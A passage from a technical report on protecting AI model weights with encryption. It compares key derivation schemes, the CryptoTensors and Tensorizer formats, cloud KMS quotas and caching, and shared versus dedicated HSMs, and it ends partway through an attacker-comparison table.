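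A thief who steals one piece key can't use it to calculate the checkpoint key or any other piece key, but one who steals the checkpoint key can calculate every piece key, because the names, positions and salt are not secret. Calculating 200 shard keys takes 200 short hash calculations, which together take less than a millisecond.

Random data keys avoid this risk only if their parent stays in the HSM. Some systems wrap random keys under a "master key" and then send the master key to the loading server:

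| | Random keys, wrapped by the HSM | Random keys, wrapped under a key that the server receives | Keys derived from a checkpoint key |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMS requests to load 200 shards on one server | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| If one shard key leaks | 5 GB exposed | 5 GB exposed | 5 GB exposed |
| If the parent leaks from a server | Cannot happen, because the server never has it | All 200 keys exposed | All 200 keys exposed |
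| Can the developer destroy one shard's key alone? | Yes | Yes | No, not while the checkpoint key exists |

In the middle column, the thief also needs the wrapped keys, but these are usually in the same storage as the ciphertext.

For servers that load the entire model, using derived keys sacrifices very little security. A thief with the servers' role could unwrap all 200 random keys anyway, and derivation reduces the number of unwrap requests to one. If the developer wants different roles to read different parts of the model, the parent key must stay with the HSM or another trusted service that gives each role only the keys it may use.

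### CryptoTensors, a format with one key per tensor

*CryptoTensors*, a December 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues from Huawei and two Chinese universities, describes a format that belongs in the middle column. It extends Safetensors and keeps the header readable. To save a model, the program:

1. generates a random key for each tensor that the developer has chosen to encrypt;
2. encrypts the tensor with AES-GCM under that 256-bit key, and wraps the key under a master key;
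3. adds the wrapped keys, nonces and tags to the header, along with the addresses of the master key and the signature-checking key, and the access policies;
4. signs the header.

The tags are in the header, so the ciphertext is the same length as the plaintext and every tensor stays at its usual position. Existing Safetensors programs can therefore open the file, but they read the ciphertext as weights.

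A compatible program first checks the signature, then checks its machine against a local policy. It can fetch the master key from a file, a web address or a key broker (a service that releases keys to approved machines). Before sending the key, the broker also checks the signature and applies a second policy, which may require attestation. The program then decrypts each tensor on first use.

The broker's policy matters more than the local one, because someone who controls the loading machine can change the program to skip the local policy. Neither policy has any effect once the machine has the master key, which unwraps every tensor key in the file. Loading servers should also accept only signing keys configured in advance. If the program trusts whatever signature-checking key the header points to, an attacker can replace the entire file and sign it with their own key.

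Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the file but no keys and that the broker is trustworthy. They leave the security of key distribution out of scope. Their design therefore addresses two of the six attackers, the disk thief and the outsider with storage access.

They tested a prototype on six Qwen3 models, an open-weight family from Alibaba, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Encryption added about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 178 KB for the 707 tensors of the largest model. At that rate, 1,300 tensors would add 325 KB to the running example. The effect on time was much larger:

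| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary Safetensors | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Save with PyTorch | 77 s | 150 s |
| Save with NumPy, a Python library for arrays | 76 s | 139 s |
| Load with NumPy | 41 s | 95 s |
| Load with PyTorch | 1.6 s | 95 s |
| Load in Transformers, Hugging Face's model library | 21 s | 108 s |
| Load in vLLM, a program for serving models | 7.6 s | 112 s |

Once vLLM had loaded the model, it generated about 43 tokens per second in both cases, so decryption slows server startup but not token generation.

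Most of the added time came from copying data. In a profile of one tensor of about 300 MiB, encryption added 0.21 seconds to saving, of which the cipher took 0.046 seconds and copying the tensor to a new buffer took 0.165. Loading the same tensor in PyTorch took 0.41 seconds: 0.185 for copying, 0.168 for converting the result into a Python object, and 0.055 for decryption. At that decryption speed, decrypting all 65 GB of the 32B model would take about 12 of the 95 seconds.

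The sixtyfold slowdown in PyTorch is misleading because the file was already in memory. The test server stored its files on a single hard disk, which might deliver 0.2 GB per second and would need over five minutes to read the model, yet the unencrypted load took 1.6 seconds. PyTorch was mapping cached data without copying it, while the encrypted version had to process every byte. Neither result predicts how long a server would take to load the model over a network.

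The prototype's peak memory use in the PyTorch loading test was also about three times the baseline, because it held several copies of the data at once. The prototype made minimal changes to the Safetensors code, and the paper describes removing the extra buffers as future work.

CryptoTensors, a public library based on their idea, has since addressed some of this. It now offers a second version of the format with 2 MiB chunks, can pass decrypted data to Python without copying it again, and can rewrap the tensor keys when the master key changes. Version 0.2.3, dated March 2 on PyPI (2026), decrypts data in place and builds each chunk's nonce from a starting value plus the chunk's number, so it can detect reordered chunks, as STREAM does.

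### Tensorizer, a format with one key and many chunks

Tensorizer, a loader from the AI cloud company CoreWeave, uses a single key and reaches 31 GiB per second on about 26 processor cores. *Tensor Encryption*, part of its documentation, describes splitting the weights into chunks of up to 2 MiB and encrypting each with XSalsa20-Poly1305, an authenticated cipher. The authentication tags are separate from the data, so the program can work in place without allocating new memory.

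At that speed, the 1 TB checkpoint would take 30 seconds to decrypt. The CryptoTensors prototype would need about 24 minutes at the rate it achieved with the 32B model. A 25-gigabit connection takes 320 seconds to deliver the checkpoint, so a server using Tensorizer could decrypt chunks as they arrived and add almost no delay.

Tensorizer provides weaker integrity protection. CoreWeave's *Tensorizer* warns that the program neither encrypts nor authenticates tensor names, types, shapes and sizes, and that it doesn't detect reordered or missing chunks. An attacker with write access to storage could swap two of the roughly 477,000 chunks in a 1 TB file without either failing its check. A signed manifest with a hash of the complete file would catch this, provided the server checks the hash before answering users.

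Key storage is the developer's responsibility. The example in CoreWeave's *tensorizer 2.12.1* (2026) generates a random key and writes it unencrypted to a file called "tensor.key". A developer with a key hierarchy should have the KMS wrap the key instead.

Tensorizer can also derive the key from a passphrase, using Argon2id, a function designed to make guessing slow. Each guess takes about half a second and 256 MiB of memory at the default setting, but that isn't enough to protect a weak passphrase. A thief with 1,000 processor cores could try ten billion passphrases in two months. CoreWeave recommends random keys where possible.

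vLLM already supports Tensorizer, including its encryption (*Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer*), so Tensorizer is easier to adopt than most encrypted formats. Because of its speed, Tensorizer with a signed manifest is a better starting point for the running example than the CryptoTensors prototype. Per-tensor keys would be worth their extra complexity only if different roles read different tensors.

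### Encrypting only some tensors

*CryptoTensors* lets a developer encrypt selected tensors and leave the rest in plaintext. On Qwen3-8B, which has 399 tensors, encrypting a random 10 percent of them increased saving time by about 5 percent. Zhu and colleagues argue that partial encryption can provide strong confidentiality, citing model compression research in which a small fraction of weights contributed most of a model's performance.

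The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it measured time and memory and did not test whether an attacker could rebuild the missing tensors. Removing important weights may badly damage a model without making it hard to repair. If the developer in the running example encrypted 10 percent of the parameters, a thief would still have the other 450 billion in plaintext. The thief could fill the gaps with random values and train only those, perhaps on answers collected from the public version of the model. That would probably cost far less than training the model from scratch, although the paper has no estimate.

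Partial encryption also saves little time, because most of the overhead it avoids comes from copying data, which better software can largely eliminate. It makes sense when the unencrypted part is already public, as with a private adapter for an open-weight model. If the developer has retrained all the weights of an open model, they are all private and need encryption.

### What a readable header reveals

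CryptoTensors and Tensorizer both leave tensor names and shapes readable. The 300 MiB tensor in the copying test, for example, has the shape 151,936 by 1,024. Such a tensor usually has one row per vocabulary entry, so its shape gives the vocabulary size and the width of the model's layers. The other tensors' names show how many layers the model has and whether it uses experts. CryptoTensors also leaves its policies readable, and an attacker may learn from them which machines can obtain the key.

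This hardly matters for an open-weight model with private changes, because the architecture is public, but it does matter for a frontier model, whose architecture a thief would otherwise have to learn elsewhere.

A developer who controls the loading program can hide the header by encrypting it under a separate data key. The program would first decrypt the header, which is a few hundred kilobytes, and could then still load single tensors. The storage system would need only a random identifier for each file, and the signed manifest could list the files by those identifiers.

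## Caching data keys when thousands of machines load a model

The number of key requests at cluster startup depends on both the number of machines loading the model and the number of keys. The running example's 250,000 KMS calls assume that each server unwraps each shard key once. But loading programs often run one process per accelerator, and each process needs slices of matrices from nearly every shard. If all 10,000 processes unwrap the keys separately, they make 2 million calls. If each server instead unwraps only one checkpoint key, the total is 1,250 calls.

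### Quotas and prices

The calls are cheap. AWS charges $0.03 per 10,000 requests, so 250,000 calls cost 75 cents and 2 million cost $6. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing* lists the same rate for symmetric keys held in HSMs. An answer on Microsoft's support forum, *How to correctly estimate Azure Key Vault cost*, puts HSM keys at about $0.15 per 10,000 operations, or $30 for 2 million. Azure Managed HSM, Microsoft's dedicated service, charges an hourly fee instead, which CostBench's *Azure Key Vault pricing verification* recorded as $3.20 in June 2026.

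The number of calls allowed per second matters more, and the default limits differ by a factor of 500:

| Service | Calls per second | Time for 250,000 calls | Time for 2 million calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, three large regions | 100,000 | 2.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| AWS KMS, most other regions | 10,000 | 25 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Azure Managed HSM, AES-256 keys | About 2,200 | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |
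| AWS KMS with a custom key store | 1,800 | 2.3 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Google Cloud KMS, HSM keys | 500 | 8 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Azure Key Vault, 2,048-bit RSA keys in HSMs | 200 | 21 minutes | 2.8 hours |

AWS's *Request quotas* lists a quota of 20,000 calls a second in six other regions. Customers can ask for a higher quota, except with a custom key store, where the keys are in HSMs that the customer rents or runs. The quota covers a whole account in one region, including calls that services such as S3 make for the customer, so restarting a model can slow down unrelated systems. When one account uses another account's key, AWS counts the call against the caller's quota, so a developer can avoid this slowdown by giving the loading servers their own account.

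Google Cloud changed its quota system in February 2026 and now allows 3 million "tokens" a minute for HSM keys, according to *Quotas*. Each symmetric decryption uses 100 tokens, which gives the 500 calls a second in the table. Google serves calls above this limit when it has spare capacity.

Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault service limits* lists a limit of 2,000 operations per vault every 10 seconds with 2,048-bit RSA keys, but only 250 with 4,096-bit keys. With the longer keys, 250,000 calls would take 2.8 hours. Managed HSM has no such quota and runs as fast as its hardware allows. Each instance has three partitions, but Microsoft recommends planning for the throughput of one partition if an application needs a guaranteed rate. The table uses that one-partition rate.

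A loading program can avoid much of the problem by unwrapping each key just before it downloads the corresponding shard. Over a 25-gigabit connection, the checkpoint takes 320 seconds to download, which spreads the 250,000 calls to about 780 a second. AWS KMS can handle that rate easily, even with a custom key store, but it is still too high for Google's guaranteed rate or a single Azure vault.

### When a whole cluster restarts

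A KMS that receives too many calls rejects the excess, which is called throttling. Google and Azure return error 429, "too many requests", and AWS returns a throttling exception. The client then has to try again, and when thousands of clients retry on the same schedule, their calls arrive together and are throttled again.

Suppose the power returns after a failure and every server immediately requests all its keys, sending 250,000 calls to a KMS that accepts 10,000 a second. The KMS rejects 240,000 of them. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault throttling guidance* recommends exponential backoff, which means waiting 1 second before the first retry, then 2, 4, 8 and 16. If every server follows this schedule exactly, the retries arrive in bursts 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds after the start. The KMS answers 10,000 calls from each burst and is idle in between. After six attempts, 190,000 calls are still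 unanswered, although the KMS could have answered all 250,000 in 25 seconds.

The remedy is jitter, a random variation in the waiting time. If each client waits a random time up to the limit for that retry, roughly 10,000 calls succeed on the first attempt, followed by 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 on the next four retries. The remaining 90,000 fit easily into the final 16-second window. Microsoft also advises staggering deployments so that fewer machines start together.

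AWS's client libraries add jitter by default. AWS's *Retry behavior* also describes an adaptive mode, which can delay even the first request. This mode is for programs that call one resource, get throttled often and can tolerate delays, and a server loading a model fits that description well.

Retries also need a limit. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* warns that unlimited retries can create a backlog that leads to a "metastable" failure, in which the overload continues after its original cause has gone. But a program that gives up too early fails unnecessarily. Bookman reported in *Increase quota requested for CryptoRequestsPerMinutePerProject for Terra projects* that starting many jobs at once on Terra, a biomedical research platform, exceeded a Google quota of 600 calls a minute, and some jobs failed after three attempts. A loading server should pause and try again later,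 keeping the keys it has already unwrapped. If it exits and a supervisor program restarts it, it has to request all 200 again.

### A local cache of data keys

The AWS Encryption SDK can keep unwrapped data keys in memory for reuse. According to AWS's *Data key caching details*, it handles each request as follows:

1. It searches the cache for a key that matches the request.
2. If it finds one, it checks the key against the limits that the developer has set.
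3. If the key is within the limits, the SDK uses it. Otherwise, it discards the key and asks the KMS.
4. It saves the KMS's answer, including the plaintext data key, in the cache.

AWS's *Setting cache security thresholds* describes three limits on a cached data key. The developer must set a maximum age, and can also limit how many messages or bytes the key encrypts. Those two limits default to 2^32 messages and 2^63 − 1 bytes, which are too high to matter for a checkpoint. They also apply only to encryption, so only the age limit restricts a server that just decrypts shards.

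This cache doesn't help a server that has just booted, because it starts empty and the server must make 200 calls to unwrap 200 different keys. Caching helps only when the same machine needs the same key again, such as when eight processes on a server load the same shards. Those processes can't share a cache held in one process's memory, so the developer would run a small key agent on each server to unwrap each key once for all eight. That reduces 2 million calls to 250,000. The agent can also keep the keys when the model process crashes and restarts.

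The agent must prevent simultaneous requests from each triggering a KMS call. AWS's *Caching KMS data keys in multi-thread environments* describes a "cache stampede" at NICE Actimize, a maker of financial crime detection software. Whenever a cached key expired, many threads requested new data keys at the same time. Nearly one in three database records ended up with its own key, so the caches used for reading rarely held the right one. NICE Actimize changed its cache so that one thread calls the KMS while the others wait, and its KMS costs fell by 77 percent.

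Caching can also help when a checkpoint is written. If one data key encrypts all 200 shards, each server needs only one unwrap to load them. But the SDK reuses a cached key only for requests with the same encryption context, so including the shard number in the context gives each shard its own key. To share one key, the developer would have to leave the number out of the KMS request and bind it to the shard's ciphertext instead.

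AWS recommends as little caching as an application's cost and speed targets allow. If raising the quota solves the problem, AWS advises against caching.

### Intermediate keys held for a limited time

An intermediate key reduces the number of calls even when every cache is empty. The Encryption SDK's version is the hierarchical keyring. It uses a "branch key", which the KMS wraps under the root key and which the developer stores in a table in DynamoDB, AWS's database service. AWS describes how a server decrypts with it:

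1. The server reads the wrapped data key and sees which branch key it needs.
2. If that branch key isn't in its cache, it fetches the wrapped copy from the table and has the KMS unwrap it.
3. It combines the branch key with a 16-byte random salt, stored beside the wrapped data key, to derive a wrapping key.
4. It uses the wrapping key to unwrap the data key locally.

Only the second step involves the KMS. In the running example, using one branch key for the model reduces the number of KMS calls from 250,000 to 1,250. Each server must still make its own call because the table stores only the wrapped branch key.

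The keyring's default cache prevents stampedes by having one thread refresh the branch key 10 seconds before it expires. However, the Python version doesn't support multithreaded programs, and most model-loading code is in Python. A key agent written in Rust or Go would avoid this problem. The keyring also ties the developer to AWS's format, since AWS's *Data key caching* (2026) states that only this keyring can decrypt what it has encrypted. A developer who already derives shard keys from one checkpoint key gets the same reduction without a branch key.

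S3 Bucket Keys apply the same idea to server-side encryption. Without them, S3 calls the KMS for every request to read an object encrypted under a KMS key. Programs usually download large files in pieces, so there can be many more calls than shards. If each server reads each 5 GB shard in 50 MB pieces, S3 makes 200 × 100 × 1,250 = 25 million calls. At 10,000 calls a second, this takes 42 minutes and costs $75.

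With S3 Bucket Keys on, S3 temporarily keeps a key for the whole bucket (a storage container) and uses it to handle the objects' data keys. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* explains that S3 fetches this key at least once per requester. AWS says sessions with the same role and matching restrictions can now share the key, so 1,250 servers with one role should need very few KMS calls. Oracle offers a similar feature and recommends it for AI systems that repeatedly load models or checkpoints.

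### One loader that supplies the others

Microsoft's throttling guidance also suggests a fan-out pattern, in which one machine fetches a secret and passes it to all the others. In the running example, one loader would unwrap the 200 shard keys and send them to 1,250 servers over authenticated, encrypted connections. The copies total only 8 MB.

The loader could decrypt the weights and send those instead. The other servers would then need no permission to unwrap keys, and someone who stole their credentials couldn't use them to decrypt keys through the KMS. But one machine would need days to send 1,250 copies of the checkpoint, so the servers would have to pass shards on to each other. Those shards would be unencrypted, so the connections between servers would need encryption too. For most developers it is simpler to let servers share the encrypted shards and get the keys separately.

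| Method | KMS calls for a full restart | Time at 500 calls a second | Keys at risk on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every process unwraps every shard key | 2 million | 67 minutes | 200 shard keys |
| One agent per server | 250,000 | 8 minutes | 200 shard keys |
| One checkpoint or branch key per server | 1,250 | 2.5 seconds | Everything under that key |
| One loader distributes 200 shard keys | 200 | 0.4 seconds | Keys for every model the loader handles |

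With the last method, the KMS checks only the loader's identity, so the loader has to decide which other servers may have the keys. If it authorizes the wrong server, the key policy offers no protection.

### Choosing how long to keep a key

A cached data key is plaintext in ordinary memory, where an intruder may find it. AWS warns developers never to store plaintext data keys on disk, so the agent's memory should also stay out of swap files and crash dumps. Caching also delays revocation, because a server can keep using its cached keys until they expire, even after the developer withdraws its permission. The KMS log has fewer entries too, because one unwrap may cover many reads.

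Two numbers determine a reasonable lifetime: how often servers reload the model and how long the developer can wait for a revocation to take effect. If reloads happen at random, on average once every R minutes per server, and the agent keeps keys for T minutes, the share of reloads that still need the KMS is

R / (R + T)

If production servers reload the model every 6 hours on average, 1,250 servers without a cache make 250,000 calls in that time, or about 12 a second. Caching keys for 15 minutes would avoid only 4 percent of these calls, and avoiding half would require keeping the keys for 6 hours. Twelve calls a second is within all the quotas, so the production servers should erase each key after use.

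A test cluster of the same size might reload every 20 minutes. It would make 208 calls a second, slightly more than one Azure vault allows. To keep the rate to 150, the cache lifetime T must satisfy 208 × 20 / (20 + T) ≤ 150, so T must be at least 7.8 minutes. Even if the developer can accept a revocation delay of 15 minutes, there is no reason to cache keys for longer than eight.

Even then, a full reboot would empty the caches and cause 250,000 calls, which would take 21 minutes. With one checkpoint key per server, the reboot would use about 6 seconds of quota, and the test cluster wouldn't need the 8-minute cache.

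A cached key's lifetime limits access only if the software enforces it. Ecosyste.ms' *Key Caching behavior in the DynamoDB Encryption Client* reproduces a security advisory about another AWS encryption library. One of the library's caches was supposed to recheck permissions after a set time but didn't, so programs could keep using keys after the developer had revoked access. Version 1.15.0 fixed the flaw. Developers can check for the same flaw by revoking access to a test key and timing how long a server can still decrypt with it.

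To cut off a compromised server, the developer has to stop it as well as withdraw its permission, because the weights are already in its memory.

### Whether caching defeats the purpose of the HSM

The root key stays in the HSM even if 1,250 servers cache data keys in ordinary memory. Any server that decrypts a shard must hold that shard's data key, with or without a cache, and an intruder who is present when the server unwraps the key can copy it immediately, however long the key is cached.

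Caching helps an intruder who reaches a server after it has decrypted a shard. Without caching, the server needs each shard key for about 1.6 seconds while it downloads and decrypts the shard. An 8-minute cache keeps the key in memory 300 times as long. The plaintext weights stay in memory far longer than the key, but a key is much easier to smuggle out.

The objection is strongest when a cached key gives access to data that the server would never load. If a developer uses one branch key for all its models, a server running a public model holds a key that can also unwrap an unreleased model's data keys. An intruder on that server who obtained the unreleased model's files and wrapped keys could decrypt them without making a request that the KMS could refuse. Each model should therefore have its own branch key, and the key policy should let only that model's servers unwrap it.

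## Shared cloud key services compared with dedicated HSMs

A shared key service such as AWS KMS uses the same HSMs for many customers' root keys. A developer can instead rent a dedicated HSM or keep the root key outside the cloud. Both options take more work, and they make no difference against most of the six attackers.

### Four places to keep a root key

AWS KMS, Azure Key Vault Premium and Google Cloud HSM are shared services. The provider separates customers through encryption under its internal keys and checks on each request. The customer writes the key policy, and the provider runs everything else. According to AWS's *Key stores*, a customer can import a key and give it an expiry date, but the same HSMs still use it.

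A single-tenant HSM is run by the provider for one customer. In AWS CloudHSM, the customer rents a cluster of HSMs on its own private network and creates their users. AWS keeps a limited login to monitor the HSMs, make encrypted backups and copy logs. Programs can call the cluster directly over a connection that AWS can't read, or they can call AWS KMS, which forwards each request to the cluster. A direct call returns the data key from the HSM to the loading server, while a call through KMS passes the key through AWS's servers.

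Microsoft has two single-tenant products. Cloud HSM serves programs that customers run on their own virtual machines, while Managed HSM also works with other Azure services. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* (July 2026) explains that each Managed HSM customer generates a "security domain", which Microsoft would need to decrypt the keys or recover the cluster. The customer protects this domain with several RSA keys kept offline, and a quorum of those keys is needed for recovery.

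A single-tenant HSM service may give a customer only part of a device. A Managed HSM instance, for example, is a group of isolated partitions on Marvell HSM cards. RAND's SL3 benchmark bars keys from hardware shared with other organizations, so a developer who wants to meet it should ask who uses the rest of the card. Google also sells a single-tenant version of Cloud HSM.

With an external key service, the cloud provider has to call a key manager that the developer controls. AWS's *External key stores* describes a design with two layers of encryption:

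```
wrapped key = Encrypt(external key, Encrypt(AWS key, data key))
```

To unwrap a data key:

1. The loading server calls AWS KMS, which checks the key policy.
2. AWS KMS sends the wrapped key to a proxy, a program that the developer runs.
3. The proxy applies any rules of its own, and the external key manager removes the outer layer.
4. An AWS HSM removes the inner layer, and AWS KMS returns the data key to the server.

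Neither AWS nor the external key manager can unwrap the data key alone. AWS receives the unwrapped key in step 4, but the external manager never does. Google's External Key Manager also sends requests to an outside key manager. Microsoft's version is a preview for data that Azure services encrypt on a customer's behalf, so it doesn't yet suit a developer who encrypts shards before uploading them.

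Finally, the developer can put HSMs in its own building and have the loading servers call them directly. If those servers are in the cloud, the data keys still end up there.

### Who can use, change or destroy the key

| | Shared KMS | Single-tenant cloud HSM | External key service | HSM on the developer's premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the key? | Identities that the key policy accepts | Users or roles defined for that HSM | Identities that both the provider and the proxy accept | Users defined in the HSM |
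| Who can change the policy? | The developer's cloud administrators | The developer's HSM administrators | Each side, for its own check | The developer's HSM administrators |
| Who updates the firmware? | The provider | The provider | The developer, for the external HSM | The developer |
| Who can destroy the key? | The developer's cloud administrators, or the provider | The developer's HSM administrators | Either side, by destroying its layer | The developer |
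| Who could receive a legal order to use it? | The provider or the developer | The developer, or the provider for whatever it can still reach | The developer, or whoever hosts the external HSM | The developer |

AWS states that nobody, including its own employees, can retrieve a customer's plaintext root key from its shared key service or use the key without permission. The HSM hardware and the quorum rules for operators support the first claim. The second depends more on ordinary software, because AWS's servers check the key policy before the HSM receives a request. In AWS's published design, nothing in the unwrapping step would stop a compromised server from skipping that check. AWS also writes the firmware for these HSMs, whereas an outside company maintains the firmware for CloudHSM, whose modules accept only updates signed with a key that AWS doesn't have.

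Managed HSM puts the policy check in protected hardware as well. Microsoft runs request handling and access control in Intel SGX enclaves, which are shielded areas of memory, and keeps the permissions separate from Azure's general permission system. Customers can get a signed proof that the HSM generated a key. They must still trust Intel's and Marvell's hardware and Microsoft's enclave code.

The external key gives the clearest guarantee. If the developer disconnects it, AWS cannot unwrap anything stored under it, whatever AWS's employees or software do, although AWS services can still use data keys they have already cached.

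The difference matters when authorities demand data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that a US provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. A provider can't hand over a root key that it can't extract, but it might be able to have the HSM unwrap a data key. Courts have not settled whether they can make a company write new software for such a purpose. The FBI sought an order of this kind against Apple in 2016, over a locked iPhone, but withdrew before the courts resolved the question. With an external or on-premises HSM, the authorities have to approach the developer, who then learns of the order and can contest it. They could still order the provider to copy weights from the memory of a server it rents out.

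Google can attach a reason code to each key request, including one for legal demands, so that an external key manager can refuse requests with that code. However, Google chooses the code, so this control depends partly on trusting Google to report the reason accurately.

### Speed, price and availability

Dedicated HSMs have fixed capacity. For the running example, the relevant figure is how long they take to handle the 250,000 unwraps of a full restart:

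| HSM | Operations per second | Time for 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudHSM, two modules | 2,000 (RSA-2048) | 2.1 minutes |
| AWS CloudHSM, six modules | 5,000 (RSA-2048) | 50 seconds |
| Azure Managed HSM | 2,200 (AES-256) | 1.9 minutes |
| Azure Cloud HSM | 10,000 (AES-256) | 25 seconds |
| Azure Cloud HSM | 1,100 (RSA-2048) | 3.8 minutes |
| External key manager tested by Thales | 500 | 8.3 minutes |
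| Gemalto appliance | 10,000 (RSA-2048) | 25 seconds |

The CloudHSM figures are signing rates, because AWS lists no AES rates beside them. RSA signing and unwrapping use the same private-key calculation, and Microsoft's *Service limits* gives identical rates for the two on Cloud HSM. The Azure figures are for one partition of three and assume every request uses the same key. The Gemalto figure comes from Microsoft's *Announcing Azure Dedicated Hardware Security Module availability*, which describes a service that Microsoft has since closed to new customers.

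Cloud HSM can store at most 3,200 AES keys. A developer who kept the 200 shard keys of every checkpoint there would fill it after 16 checkpoints, which is another reason to store data keys outside the HSM in wrapped form.

An external service also has to respond quickly. *XKS architecture*, from the HSM vendor Futurex, cites AWS's advice that a proxy should handle about 1,800 requests a second and respond within 250 milliseconds. In Thales' *AWS XKS Performance Summary*, a deployment using an older version of the company's key manager met that time limit at up to 500 requests a second. Handling 1,800 would take four such deployments, assuming perfect scaling. Azure has the same time limit, and Securosys' *Configure Azure* warns that slower requests fail.

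Cost is seldom the deciding factor. At the $3.20 an hour mentioned earlier, Azure Managed HSM costs about $28,000 a year, close to the purchase price of the most expensive HSM that Ledger cited. If the running example's 10,000 accelerators cost $2 an hour each, they would cost more than that in less than an hour and a half. AWS charges an hourly fee for each CloudHSM module, even when it is idle. Staff to run the HSMs would probably cost more than the HSMs themselves.

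Availability commitments differ more than prices. AWS promises 99.999 percent availability for keys in its standard service, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. It makes no such promise for keys that AWS KMS reaches through CloudHSM or an external store, although CloudHSM has its own service agreement. Microsoft's commitment for Managed HSM ends where the service calls the customer's external proxy.

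### The case for a shared service

AWS says all its key stores are equally secure and advises against a custom key store unless a regulation explicitly requires one. It recommends external key stores for almost no customers. Microsoft describes external keys as a way to meet specific rules and expects most customers to be safer with Managed HSM. Both companies also sell the dedicated products, so their advice deserves some weight.

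The main argument for shared key services is that customers make mistakes when they manage their own HSMs. A shared service has a large team that replaces failed modules, copies keys between them and updates firmware, usually without customers noticing. CloudHSM customers have to choose the number of modules and spread them across data centers themselves. AWS backs up a cluster once a day, so if its only module fails, any key created since the last backup is lost. AWS also can't recover keys for a customer who loses the login credentials.

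Even routine upgrades need attention. The certificate for an older CloudHSM model became historical in January 2026, and AWS told customers to migrate to a newer one. *Increased Authentication Latency with AWS CloudHSM hsm2m.medium Instance Type*, from the secrets-management software company HashiCorp, describes how logins on the new model slowed down when many clients connected at once, as 1,250 loading servers would after a cluster restart. AWS fixed the firmware in December 2025, but customers with existing CloudHSM clusters also had to reset their users' passwords.

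The shared service also has better controls for encrypting checkpoints. Its key policies can require a particular encryption context, and they work with the short-lived credentials that cloud servers already use. A server that calls CloudHSM directly logs in with a username and password, which stay valid until someone changes them.

### The case for a dedicated HSM

A shared service concentrates risk. Customers in an AWS KMS domain depend on the same domain key, so an error in AWS's code or a successful attack on its operators could expose all of them. The most capable attackers also have more reason to target a system that protects thousands of companies. Even a large provider can lose an important key, as Microsoft did when its signing key was stolen in 2023.

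Dedicated HSMs aren't shared with other customers, and they remove some of the provider's powers. A developer that calls CloudHSM directly no longer depends on AWS to check the key policy, and its data keys don't pass through a KMS host. AWS's statement that all the options are equally secure is therefore too broad. It is reasonable for outside attackers, but not if AWS is the attacker, because AWS itself says that with external stores it can't decrypt without the customer's key.

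Dedicated HSMs and shared key services sometimes use the same hardware. Marvell's certificate #4703 covers AWS's newer CloudHSM model as well as Azure Key Vault and Managed HSM. Marvell also supplies Azure Cloud HSM (Marvell, 2025). A developer who wraps each data key twice to guard against a flaw in one vendor's product would gain little by pairing AWS CloudHSM with Azure Managed HSM. Pairing either one with AWS KMS, which uses AWS's own module, would be better.

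### Microsoft's HSM chip in each server

All four arrangements send the data key to the loading server, where an intruder can copy it from memory. In the talk *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, Microsoft hardware architect Kelly (2025) describes central HSMs as hard to scale and impractical for some workloads. Microsoft has therefore put a security chip, the Azure Integrated HSM, into its new servers. The central service still manages the root key, while the chip holds the keys the server is currently using. A program sends data to the chip and gets back the result. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* (April 2026) states that the keys should never appear in the memory of the server or its virtual machines.

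For weights, the central service could encrypt a data key so that only one chip could unwrap it. The server would then pass the shard's ciphertext through the chip and receive plaintext weights. While on the server, an intruder could use the chip as a decryption oracle and read the weights from memory, but couldn't take the keys. That would make limits on outgoing traffic more useful, because a thief would have to transfer out the weights instead of the much smaller keys.

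The Azure Integrated HSM chip supports a suitable cipher, AES-256-GCM, but the product isn't suitable yet. Most models run on Linux servers with accelerators, and in May 2026, Microsoft's *Azure Integrated Hardware Security Module overview* limited the product to Windows virtual machines on certain general-purpose AMD servers, with Linux support "coming soon". The overview also excluded confidential virtual machines, although Microsoft's *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware* lists them among the chip's intended uses.

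The integrated chip's speed is also unknown. Keeping up with a 25-gigabit connection requires 3.1 GB per second. Azure Cloud HSM's listed rate of 10,000 AES operations per second, at 4 KB each, is only 41 MB per second, so the checkpoint would take 6.8 hours. The integrated chip should be much faster because it has AES circuits and three processors for moving data, and the data doesn't have to cross a network to reach it. But Microsoft's documentation and firmware pages don't list its throughput, so a developer would have to measure it.

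To avoid the speed problem, the chip could hold only the checkpoint key and use it to decrypt the 200 shard keys, which total 6,400 bytes, while the server's ordinary processors decrypt the weights. Each server would need to call the central service once per boot, because the chip loses its keys when the server restarts. An intruder could still steal shard keys from memory, but not the checkpoint key that protects them.

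Russinovich and Dighe (2026) presented the project in *Open-source Integrated HSM for hardware security*, an October post on Microsoft's Azure blog. Microsoft had already published the firmware and an independent audit report in April, and planned to release the driver and other software. Outsiders can now look for flaws like those Ledger found in a closed product. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the firmware it runs, which customers can compare with an approved version. This check is most convincing if somebody outside Microsoft can build identical firmware from the source code. Publishing the firmware doesn't rule out a flaw or backdoor in the silicon.

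Other companies may adopt the design. Design & Reuse's *Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle Establish OCP Working Group to Standardize Data Center* reproduces an October 2026 announcement that the three companies will write an open specification for HSMs inside servers.

### Which attackers each arrangement affects

An attacker who steals the identity that the loading servers use to unwrap keys can use a dedicated HSM as a decryption oracle, just as they could use AWS KMS. With CloudHSM, the stolen identity is the HSM username and password, and two modules can unwrap all 200 shard keys in about a tenth of a second. With an external store, AWS accepts the stolen role and forwards 200 requests to the developer's proxy. These requests look like one server loading the model, and an on-premises HSM answers them too.

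If a dedicated HSM is on a private network, an attacker must get onto that network before they can reach it. A key policy that accepts requests only from the developer's own network creates much the same obstacle for a shared service.

Compared with a shared KMS, the alternatives change the outcome as follows:

| Attacker | Single-tenant HSM, called directly | External key service | HSM on the developer's premises |
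|---|---|---|---|
| Thief of disks or backups | No change | No change | No change |
| Outsider with storage access | No change | No change | No change |
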